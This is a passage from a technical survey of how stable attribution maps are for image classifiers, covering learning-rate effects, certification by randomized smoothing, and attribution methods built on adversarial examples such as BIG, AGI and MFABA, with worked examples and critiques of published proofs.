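Attributions depend on curvature in the input, however. The two are connected because a layer multiplies its weights by its input. Suppose the first layer computes Wx, and let u be the gradient of an output with respect to the result. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights has length ‖u‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most ‖W‖‖u‖. Both contain u, so

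(‖x‖² / ‖W‖²) × ‖input gradient‖² ≤ ‖weight gradient‖²

Similar terms for the other layers add up to a factor C(x) in place of the one in brackets. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine this inequality with an earlier result that total curvature in the weights is at most 2/η for a squared loss, and obtain approximately

expected input curvature ≤ 2 / (η C(x))

Their first proposition concludes that, on average, the larger of two learning rates gives lower input curvature. It makes three assumptions:

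- Training with a constant learning rate has nearly converged to a stable minimum.
- The loss is twice differentiable in both the weights and the inputs.
- C(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The last assumption held in an experiment with a three-layer network on MNIST. The second assumption fails at the bends of a ReLU network. Mehrpanah and colleagues base their explanations on the gradient of the log-probability instead of the raw class score. This gives a ReLU network nonzero second derivatives between the bends but does not remove the bends.

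The proof also has a weak step, because a lower ceiling on curvature does not imply lower curvature. The proof relies on the distance between curvature and ceiling shrinking as the learning rate rises, but for a given ceiling, a smaller distance means higher curvature. If the ceilings are 10 and 5 and the distances are 9 and 1, the curvatures are 1 and 4, so the larger learning rate gives the higher one. The conclusion needs the distance to shrink by less than the ceiling does. The proposition is best read as a plausible mechanism, and the evidence comes from the experiments.

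The experiments used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained from scratch on ImageNette. The sensitivity score is the distance between the attribution maps before and after an attack, with both maps scaled to length 1 so that only a change of direction counts. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6. During the attack, a very small penalty discourages changes in the prediction, which is a looser constraint than in the original attack.

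| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity | Accuracy, transformer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

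The explicit penalty on the squared length of the input gradient gave slightly higher accuracy but made training about four times slower. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function after training made the ResNet-50's attribution maps perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance on the ten classes. The transformer's training diverged with a single large learning rate for all layers, so its final classification layer was given a tenth of the rate used for the others.

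The comparison somewhat favours the large learning rate, because the other methods used the base rate, which the researchers had set low enough for all of them to train. The scores may also underestimate the worst case. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50 with the base rate, random perturbations gave a sensitivity of 0.20, while the attack gave only 0.10. The worst perturbation can't do less damage than a random one of the same size, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed the worst ones. Under random perturbations, raising the learning rate made the gradient and Integrated Gradients steadier but increased Grad-CAM's sensitivity from 0.01 to 0.05.

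### Why the gain often fails to reach attention maps

Many people use a transformer's attention weights as an attribution. The softmax function produces these weights, so they are positive and sum to 1. In their second proposition, Mehrpanah and colleagues relate the stability of an attention map to its entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal and zero when one patch receives all the weight. The lower the minimum entropy a layer can reach, the further an attacker can move its attention weights.

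With two patches, the weights are (p, 1 − p). If the entropy can reach zero, an attacker might move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy cannot fall below half a bit, p stays between 0.11 and 0.89 and the largest distance is 1.10. If it cannot fall below one bit, the maximum for two patches, the weights are always (½, ½) and no attack can change them.

The proof assumes a fixed number of patches and relies on the fact that a higher minimum entropy leaves fewer possible attention maps. It places no limit on the perturbation of the image, so it describes how far the attention weights could move in principle, and a small change to the image may not move them that far. Zhai and colleagues (2023) had already proved that the minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as the attention weight matrices grow, and in these experiments the matrices grew with the learning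 rate. A large learning rate can therefore make attention maps less steady while making gradient maps steadier in the same network.

At the lowest learning rate, the original attention maps were stable because they were almost uniform and contained hardly any information. Their average entropy was 5.3 in every layer, in natural-log units, and equal attention to all 196 patches of the image would give 5.28. At the highest rate, the averages fell to between 4.0 and 4.9, which means attention was less uniform. Some of the lost stability is unavoidable if a map is to highlight anything.

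To test this explanation, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights need not sum to 1. A large learning rate then made attention maps steadier in networks using the activation function GELU, but the result depended heavily on the choice of activation function. Changing the attention also rules out reusing the weights of existing transformers. They trained all their networks from scratch on small datasets, so the findings may not hold for large pretrained models.

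### Harmless shifts and spurious features

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that the usual scores penalize harmless shifts. If a saliency map traces the edge of a leaf with a line one pixel wide, an attack that moves the line sideways by one pixel can reduce the top-k overlap to zero, although a viewer would see the same leaf. The angle-based score of Mehrpanah and colleagues has the same flaw, since the two lines share no pixels and the maps are therefore at right angles.

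A looser score could count a pixel as preserved if a top-scored pixel lies within a few pixels of it after the attack. This would probably raise the scores of standard networks most where their maps are thin and scattered, and reduce the apparent benefit of robust training. It is unlikely to remove the benefit. In the targeted attack on ART, the attacker tried to make the map match that of an unrelated image, which is a much larger change than a sideways shift, and ART still resisted the attack far better than adversarial training.

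A more basic objection is that a stable attribution map may rest on a spurious feature. A classifier that recognises wolves by the snow around them can highlight the snow under every attack and get a perfect score for stability. Chen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a brittle attribution can never be trusted. They also suggest that training for stable attributions might discourage spurious features. But the snow is a large, bright region that a small perturbation can't remove, so a stability penalty does little to stop the network from relying on it.

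Explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT) tries to correct this by telling the network where to look. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, minimise a sum of four terms:

- the ordinary classification loss
- a stability loss, which compares both the predictions and the Grad-CAM maps for the original and attacked images
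- an alignment loss, which compares the Grad-CAM map with a mask of the region that should matter
- a regulariser that also trains on mixtures of images

Here the attacker tries to change the prediction, not the map, so training may never apply the stability loss to the perturbations that damage the map most. On image collections with spurious correlations and shifts between training and test data, EGAT raised accuracy under attack by 37% over competing methods and increased training time by 16%. Its maps also did better on comprehensiveness, which tests the effect of deleting the highlighted region, and sufficiency, which tests the effect of keeping only that region.

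The alignment loss constrains the Grad-CAM map directly, but it constrains what the network uses only indirectly. Grad-CAM computes the map from a late layer, where each unit responds to a wide area of the image. A unit located over the dog can still respond to the snow around it, so the map could match the mask while the network still relies on the snow. A direct test would be to change the snow, keep the dog the same, and check whether the prediction changes.

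## Attributions with a guaranteed bound on change

The stability scores of the training methods described so far were measured against particular attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to protect predictions. Results for attributions also vary with the test. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training raised the top-k overlap on MNIST by 16 percentage points. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, found that it raised the overlap on the same dataset only from 57.3% to 58.5%, but they used a different network, an l2 attack and the plain gradient instead of Integrated Gradients.

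A certificate covers every perturbation within a stated radius, including those that no attack has found. Formal verification, which other researchers use to score features, can determine exactly whether any such perturbation changes the class. But as of 2019, no exact method worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods scale better but sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

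One natural guarantee for attributions is Lipschitz stability, which means that the attributions for any two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that plain gradient maps lack this property in practice. Averaging over random noise can provide a similar guarantee, and all the certificates below rely on this averaging.

### Randomised smoothing

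Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certificate. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the top class has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no perturbation with an l2 length below R can change the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

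Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst classifier that fits the observed probabilities. Perturbing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to the top class, the one whose share falls most after the shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which is 68% after a shift of 0.2 and 50% after a shift of 0.32. Every other classifier that fits the probabilities keeps at least this share, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network's size or architecture. If only the two probabilities are known, no larger radius can be guaranteed.

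In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because the true probability could still be slightly below 1.

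More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of images with σ = 0.25, and 49% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% were both correct and certified at a radius of 3. These radii are small for images of this size. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by one step on the 0 to 255 scale is a change with an l2 norm of 1.52.

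### Certified overlap of the top pixels

Levine and colleagues extended the argument from class probabilities to saliency scores between 0 and 1, averaged over noisy copies. They proved that Φ⁻¹ of an averaged score changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ. An attack can lower one pixel's score while raising another's, so the gap between them must withstand twice that change. A pixel with averaged score s stays ahead of one with averaged score t, for every perturbation of length up to ρ, if

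Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − 2ρ/σ ) ≥ t

For example, with σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.05, a pixel that scores 0.9 stays ranked above every pixel that scores 0.81 or less.

This comparison gives a lower bound on the top-k overlap. Suppose k is 100 and the 80th-ranked pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 120th. If the overlap fell below 80%, at least 21 new pixels would enter the top 100, and at least one of them must have originally ranked 121st or lower. But the original top 80 all stay ahead of that pixel, so they would be in the new top 100 too. The overlap is therefore at least 80%.

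SmoothGrad, the usual way of averaging gradient maps, typically uses 50 noisy copies of the image. With 50 copies of an ImageNet image, the error allowance is 0.395 per score, so the certificate can only use gaps larger than 0.79 between scores. Levine and colleagues reduced the allowance to 0.031 by using 8,192 copies, but the certified overlap was still close to zero, probably because most gradient scores are small compared with the largest, which leaves few wide gaps.

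Sparsified SmoothGrad marks the highest-scored pixels in each noisy copy with 1 and the rest with 0, then averages these marks across the copies. If it marks the top tenth, a pixel's averaged score is the share of copies in which it reached the top tenth. Pixels that consistently rank high therefore score close to 1. On ImageNet, the method gave useful bounds.

A map with a weak certificate can still resist attacks. Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients, resisted attacks on CIFAR-10 about as well as a slightly softened version of Sparsified SmoothGrad, but its best certificate on ImageNet guaranteed an overlap of only 0.02%.

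### The angle between two smoothed maps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the attribution over a ball of radius r around the image. An attack moves the centre of the ball, but the old and new balls overlap, so the average can change only through the parts they don't share. If no attribution is longer than M, the smoothed attribution h changes by at most

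A = M × (volume in only one of the balls) / (volume of one ball)

They conclude from this that the cosine similarity between the two smoothed maps is at least ‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + A²). Cosine similarity is 1 when the maps point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The limit on the size of the change is correct, but the bound on cosine similarity does not follow from it. The proof treats a change at right angles to h as the worst case, but a change that also points partly backwards turns the map further. The function f(x) = 1 − |x| is a counterexample. Its slope is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. The slope averaged over a ball of radius 1 is −0.25 at x = 0.25 and 0.25 at x = −0.25. The output is 0.75 at both points, but the smoothed attributions have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1, which is below the formula's lower bound of 0.45.

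The argument does support a weaker bound of √(1 − A²/‖h‖²) if A is smaller than ‖h‖, which is true only when the published formula gives more than 0.71. The bounds that Wang and Kong list for fixed perturbation sizes range from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, so the corrected argument gives no guarantee in those cases. They attacked 200,000 images for each MNIST setting without finding a violation, but again, failed attacks don't prove that the bound holds.

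Smoothing did not always help against attacks. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the top-k overlap of Integrated Gradients from 47% to 53% for a standard network but lowered it from 71% to 67% for a network trained with IG-NORM.

### Certificates for individual pixels

Knowing that 80% of the pixels overlap does not tell us which ones are secure. Levine and colleagues also derived a bound on the rank of a single pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that produces a complete map of certified pixels. It treats attribution as segmentation, where every pixel is assigned a class, in this case "important" or "unimportant". The method works with any attribution and proceeds as follows.

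1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to make 100 noisy copies of the image.
2. Compute the attribution for each copy, and mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, test whether the probability of its most common mark is above a threshold τ, set to 0.75.
4. Certify the pixels that pass the test and abstain on the others.

All certified pixels share the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.15 × 0.67, or 0.10.

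The certificate comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021). Its method abstains on unstable pixels and certifies the rest, because smoothing each pixel separately and certifying the whole output would fail if even one pixel were unstable. The method also corrects for testing many pixels at once. With 50,176 pixels and a 0.1% chance of error in each test, there could be about 50 false certificates per image. The correction limits the chance of any false certificate in an image to 0.1%.

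The simplest correction for testing many pixels divides the permitted error by the number of pixels, so a pixel needs the same mark in at least 96 of the 100 copies to be certified. Raising τ to 0.95 makes certification impossible with only 100 copies, because a pixel with a true probability of exactly 0.95 would get the same mark in all of them 0.6% of the time, which is already more than the permitted error. Anani and colleagues found that no method certified any pixels at that threshold.

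Fischer and colleagues' proof shows that an attack within the radius cannot reverse a certified pixel's mark, but the attack can still make the method abstain on that pixel. They state the slightly stronger claim that the output for a certified pixel stays the same within the radius. Suppose a pixel has an 80% probability of being marked important, which is above the threshold. A perturbation of length 0.10 could lower that probability to 57%. The pixel would still be more likely to be marked important than unimportant, but the method would abstain on it.

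The certificate also applies only to the smoothed map. The network from the previous section that returns the larger of its two input features has a gradient of (1, 0) at (0.51, 0.50). With noise of 0.15, the first feature is larger in only 52% of noisy copies, so the averaged gradient is about (0.52, 0.48). Swapping the two values changes it to (0.48, 0.52), whereas the original gradient would switch to (0, 1). The smoothed attribution changes less because it describes the network's average behaviour around the input, although at the input itself a small change in the second feature has no effect on the output. The pixel-level method would abstain on both features, so the user would at least know that their ranking is fragile.

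### Twelve attribution methods compared

Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: three residual networks, an older convolutional network (VGG-11) and a vision transformer. The methods fall into three families.

- **Backpropagation:** the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers while preserving its total.
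- **Activation maps:** CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- **Perturbation:** occlusion, and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and combines them according to the network's output for each.

LRP and CAM were not available for the transformer. The comparison used only 100 images because of the computation required. RISE uses 6,000 masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies of an image require 600,000 runs of the network.

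RISE had the largest share of certified pixels at the input layer of the ResNet-18, followed by LRP. The other backpropagation methods, including Integrated Gradients, had almost none. Every method had a larger share when its attributions were computed at the network's final spatial layer and enlarged to the size of the image. The share generally fell as the radius grew from 0.10 to 0.22.

A certificate, like a good stability score, does not by itself show that an attribution is faithful. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels at the final layer of the convolutional networks, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

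To measure localisation, the researchers arranged four pictures of different classes in a two-by-two grid and computed attributions for the class of one picture. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall in the correct picture, which would be 25% by chance. LRP, RISE and occlusion scored close to 100% when K was 10%, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, whose attributions formed grid patterns, did no better than chance at the final layer.

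Localisation scores generally rose as K fell, partly because of arithmetic. If K is 50% and the method certifies all of the top pixels, at most half of them can fit in one quarter of the grid. The score also does not measure how many pixels a method certifies. At the input layer, the plain gradient had the best localisation with a radius of 0.10, although it certified hardly any pixels.

The faithfulness test deletes the certified important pixels, starting with those certified at the smallest K, and measures how far the network's confidence falls. At the input layer, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop and Grad-CAM the smallest. But LRP and RISE also certified the most pixels there, so the test probably deleted more of the image for them. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of pixels for every method.

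At the final layer, deleting the first group of pixels changed the predicted class for most methods. Even the uninformative grid patterns caused steep drops in confidence, which Anani and colleagues attribute to artefacts of the deletion itself.

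## Adversarial examples as the reference point for an attribution

None of these certificates determines which baseline Integrated Gradients should use. People usually use a black image for photographs, mostly by convention, although it gives every black pixel a score of zero.

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) compared a black baseline with a white one on photographs of dogs. More of the dog's pixels received a score when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and more of the attribution went to the background when it was the same colour. For a picture of a black dog and a white dog that the network labelled "Labrador retriever", the maps left it unclear which dog the network had used.

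An alternative is to derive the baseline from the network itself by using a nearby adversarial example. The attribution then shows what keeps the image in its class.

### Two boundary-based attributions

Let f be the score of the predicted class, and let x* be the closest input to x, in l2 distance, that the network assigns to a different class. Wang and colleagues define two attributions:

- The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of f at x* instead of at x.
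- Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients at x with x* as the baseline.

Suppose a classifier computes F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 3x₂) and predicts the positive class when F is above zero. For the input (1, 0.5), 3x₂ is 1.5, so F equals x₁, which is 1. The predicted class changes when either feature falls to zero. That takes a decrease of 1 in x₁ but only 0.5 in x₂, so the nearest boundary point is (1, 0).

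| Attribution | Where it reads the gradient | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | At (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | At (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| BIG | From (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

On the line from (0, 0), x₁ is always smaller than 3x₂, so only x₁ affects the output. On the line from (1, 0), the output rises at a rate of 3 until x₂ reaches ⅓, then stays at 1. Multiplying the average slope of 2 by the change of 0.5 in x₂ gives x₂ a score of 1.

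All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient identifies the feature that would change the output if it changed slightly from its current value. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) explains why the output is 1 rather than 0 when both features grow together from zero. BIG identifies the feature that separates the input from the nearest input that gets a different decision.

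A feature can score zero even when the classifier uses it. The positive class requires both features to be above zero, yet each attribution gives one of them a score of zero. BIG scores x₁ zero because x₁ has the same value at the boundary point as at the input. A black pixel scores zero against a black baseline for the same reason.

BIG also tends to lose the sign of a feature's effect. The earlier model, F = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, outputs 2 at (1, 8), and its nearest boundary point is about (0.35, 8.11). BIG gives the two features scores of 1.95 and 0.05, whereas Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gave 3 and −4. In a linear model, the nearest boundary point lies in the direction opposite the gradient, so each BIG score is proportional to the square of the feature's weight and cannot be negative. Deep networks are not linear, but the path from the image to the boundary is usually short, so most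 scores should still be positive.

### Why robust classifiers' gradients point at the nearest boundary

For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary everywhere. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and its gradient at x is perpendicular to the boundary that the formula for x's region would produce if it applied everywhere. The nearest real boundary may lie in another region. In the example with the minimum, the gradient (1, 0) is perpendicular to the boundary at x₁ = 0, which is twice as far away as the one at x₂ = 0.

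Wang and colleagues use this geometry to explain why maps of robust classifiers look better. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, at least as far out as x*. Then

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x*)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x*‖

If the gradient is steady enough, the ordinary saliency map is close to the boundary-based one. The inequality follows from the assumption, so the explanation depends on how steady robust classifiers' gradients are. Robust training also moves the boundary farther from the input. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, the average distance to the boundary point was 0.55 for a standard ResNet-50 and 2.62 for one trained with an l2 budget of 3, so the bound tightens only if λ falls by a factor of almost five.

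The measurements agree with the theory. The l2 distance between the two maps was 8.48 for the standard network, 0.41 for the one trained against an l2 attacker, and 2.25 and 1.61 for those trained with l-infinity budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. However, this distance depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, and robust networks often have smaller gradients. Cosine similarity would separate the two effects.

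The l2 attacker gave the closest agreement, but Lunk and colleagues found that l2 training hardly changed the sparsity of saliency maps on CIFAR-10. Whether a saliency map points at the nearest boundary therefore seems to be separate from whether it is sparse.

The definition of the boundary-based saliency map also has a problem when there are more than two classes. The boundary between "dog" and "cat" is where their scores are equal, so the difference between the two scores' gradients is perpendicular to it. The definition uses only the gradient of the predicted class. For example, if the dog score is x₁ + x₂ and the cat score is 2x₂, the boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, and the dog score's gradient, (1, 1), is parallel to it.

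### Finding the boundary and locating the object

Finding the exact nearest boundary point is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with attacks. For the standard ImageNet network, they ran projected gradient descent with seven budgets and up to 100 steps each, followed by two other attacks, and kept the closest adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, adding the second attack cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120, so the first attack alone can go far past the nearest boundary.

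For the standard ImageNet network, the search changed the class of only 72.1% of images. For the rest, the procedure returned the last point of the first attack, which still belonged to the original class. The attribution maps computed from these points do not meet the definition of a boundary-based attribution.

The researchers compared the methods by measuring the share of positive attribution that fell inside a box drawn around the object in each of 1,500 photographs.

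| Attribution | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 47% | 60% |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 47% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 50% | 65% |
| SmoothGrad | 55% | 62% |
| BIG | 54% | 74% |

BIG did best on the robust network, but SmoothGrad matched it on the standard one. The boundary-based saliency map was no better than the plain gradient, which Wang and colleagues put down to its use of a single piece of the boundary. BIG had a much larger lead on the share of attribution inside the box that is positive, with 87% on the standard network compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients. This lead probably comes from BIG's bias towards positive scores, and Wang and colleagues also suspected that the choice of reference point contributed.

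Both measures test plausibility, because the network may rely on something outside the box.

### Insertion and deletion scores

Most later work in this line uses two scores from removal tests. Both are calculated by running the network and using the probability it gives to the originally predicted class.

- **Deletion score:** replace the highest-scored pixels with a filler, step by step, and compute the area under the curve of the class probability. A lower score is better.
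- **Insertion score:** start with a picture made only of filler, restore the highest-scored pixels first, and compute the same area. A higher score is better.

For example, if the probability is 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 after restoring 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels, the insertion score is about 0.69. The insertion score measures how well a few of the highest-ranked pixels support the prediction on their own, while the deletion score measures how much of the predicted probability remains without them.

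### Adversarial Gradient Integration

BIG uses an attack to find the baseline, then integrates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image. *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) introduced Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which integrates gradients along the path of the attack instead.

1. Choose a class other than the predicted one.
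2. Attack the image towards that class, following the direction in which its score rises fastest.
3. At each step, multiply the change in each pixel by the gradient of the original class's score, and add up the results with the sign reversed.
4. Repeat for other classes and add the maps together.

The sign is reversed because the attack moves away from the image. With small enough steps, the scores for each path add up to the fall in the original class's score. Using several classes also makes the map less dependent on one neighbouring class. If the nearest boundary separates a Labrador from another breed of dog, BIG may assign low scores to features that both breeds share, even though those features distinguish the Labrador from a truck.

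Wang and colleagues object that a curved path can violate symmetry, the requirement that two interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. For F = x₁x₂, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives all the credit to x₂, while a straight line gives each feature ½. The objection applies to AGI when the class under attack treats two pixels differently. If every class treats them alike, their scores stay equal, because AGI follows steepest ascent rather than a fixed path and so changes both pixels by the same amount.

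They also note that the attack's path can be very irregular and may end at an adversarial example that is not especially close to the input. In their test with boxes, AGI placed 48% of its positive attribution on the object for the standard network and 64% for the robust one. BIG placed more there in both cases.

### MFABA

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, designed a faster method that needs only one short attack:

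1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image.
2. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The "smooth" version uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, while the "sharp" version keeps the relative sizes.
3. Repeat until the predicted class changes or the attack reaches 50 steps.
4. For each pixel, multiply its change at every step by the average of the gradients before and after the step. Add up the results and reverse the sign.

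The last step comes from a second-order expansion. If g is the gradient, Δ is the change in the image and H is the Hessian, one step changes the loss by about

g·Δ + ½ Δ·HΔ

Computing H directly would take a lot of computation, but HΔ is approximately the change in the gradient across the step. Substituting this gives ½(g_before + g_after)·Δ, and the attack has already computed both gradients. This is the trapezoidal rule for approximating an integral. For example, if L = x², a step from 0 to 1 changes the loss by 1. The gradients at the two ends are 0 and 2, so using only the first gives an estimate of 0, while using their average gives exactly 1. On CIFAR-100, the second-order version reduced the researchers' error measure from 0.102 to 0.042.

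MFABA attributes the loss, which depends on the class probabilities, instead of the raw class score. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which an attack changes the scores of three classes from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The prediction switches from the third class to the second, although the third class's score rises. An attribution of that raw score would wrongly indicate that the attack made the third class more likely. The class's probability falls from 35.6% to 33.8%, so an attribution based on probabilities gets the direction of the change right. BIG can have this problem because it attributes the raw score.

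The table combines the paper's results for a ResNet-50. The speeds are for ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.030 | 6.8 |
| BIG | 0.291 | 0.049 | 0.37 |
| AGI | 0.370 | 0.038 | 0.28 |
| MFABA, sharp | 0.324 | 0.057 | 51.6 |

MFABA was about 139 times as fast as BIG and 181 times as fast as AGI. It typically needs 3 to 10 steps, while BIG spends most of its time searching for the boundary. Each method ran with the largest batch of images it could fit in memory, which also favoured MFABA because it needs less memory per image. The evidence that MFABA is more faithful is weaker. On this network AGI had better insertion and deletion scores, and on all three networks tested MFABA had the worst deletion scores of any method listed.

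### AttEXplore and transferable attacks

An adversarial example is transferable if it also fools networks other than the one used to make it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *AttEXplore* that making such examples is much the same process as exploring decision boundaries for an attribution. A transferable example has to cross a boundary that several networks share, whereas a minimal attack may exploit a small irregularity in one network's boundary.

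AttEXplore follows an attack step by step, as MFABA does, but computes the gradients from altered copies of the image. These copies differ from the original in their frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that make up a picture. Each step moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. The method then multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient and adds the result to the pixel's score.

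A successor, AttEXplore++, replaces this attack with other published attacks. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine attacks on five ImageNet networks. The best two were MIG, which uses Integrated Gradients inside the attack, and GRA, which also uses gradients from random points near the image. The table shows insertion scores.

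| Network | AttEXplore | With ordinary projected gradient descent | With MIG | With GRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.461 | 0.407 | 0.534 | 0.497 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.412 | 0.302 | 0.435 | 0.438 |
| VGG16 | 0.303 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.588 | 0.540 | 0.525 | 0.636 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.472 | 0.367 | 0.498 | 0.410 |

AttEXplore++ uses whichever attack works best on each network, and the researchers report an average improvement of 7.57% over AttEXplore. That figure is optimistic because the attack is chosen after seeing the scores. The versions using the MIG and GRA attacks each beat AttEXplore on only four of the five networks. AttEXplore++ also had a worse deletion score than AttEXplore on all five networks, including 0.050 against 0.029 on Inception-v3.

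Zhu and colleagues conclude that transferability improves attributions, but the attacks also differ in other ways. GRA, for example, uses nearby points much as SmoothGrad does, and this could improve a map whether or not the attack transfers. MIG reintroduces the problem of choosing a baseline, because the attack itself uses Integrated Gradients.

Transferability may even make an attribution less faithful, because an attack that fools many networks tends to exploit what they have in common. If one network recognises wolves by the snow and the others do not, a map based on transferable attacks could understate how much that network relies on the snow.

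The researchers published no timings for either method, though they acknowledge that AttEXplore takes a lot of computation. A later method, FAMPE, uses attacks that treat high and low frequencies separately. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) reports that FAMPE's insertion score is on average 13.02% higher than AttEXplore's.

### Do attack paths leave the data distribution?

A network learns from photographs, and its training doesn't ensure that its gradients are informative on images unlike them. The straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim versions of the photograph, and an attack adds patterns that don't occur in photographs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, argue that most of the points these methods use are therefore out of distribution and distort the result.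 They add that if an attack has destroyed the features that identify a cat, ranking the remaining pixels does little to explain why the network classified the original image as a cat.

Their method, Local Attribution, stays close to the image. Each feature has its own budget, εᵢ = xᵢ/s, with s set to 20, so a feature can change by at most 5% of its value. Random changes within this budget would not be enough, because to first order their effects on the loss average out to zero. The method therefore uses attacks to choose the direction:

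1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
2. Return to the original image and move each feature by half its budget in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Add the change times the gradient to the feature's score.
4. Repeat 20 times, then do the same with attacks towards each of 20 other likely classes.

Every move starts from the original image, so the steps cannot accumulate. By the researchers' formula, the method takes about 420 gradient computations per image, compared with 3 to 10 steps for MFABA.

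Zhu and colleagues' reply to the objection depends on an unusual definition of "out of distribution", in which a point is out of distribution if the network no longer makes the same decision there as it did for the original image. If the network classified the original image as a cat, a meaningless pattern that it also classifies as a cat is in distribution, while a real photograph that it classifies as a dog is not. This definition avoids having to model what photographs look like, but it does not address the original worry about unfamiliar images.

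The small budget doesn't guarantee that the decision stays the same either. The algorithm never checks whether it does, and an even smaller attack can change a standard network's prediction.

The proportional budget also brings back the problem with black pixels. A feature with the value zero has a budget of zero, so it cannot change and gets no score. If zero stands for black, Local Attribution gives black pixels no score, just as Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does. Zhu and colleagues found that proportional budgets gave better insertion and deletion scores than equal budgets on every network. With a black filler, that advantage may come partly from the test itself, because inserting or deleting a black pixel changes nothing.

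### How much the scores can settle

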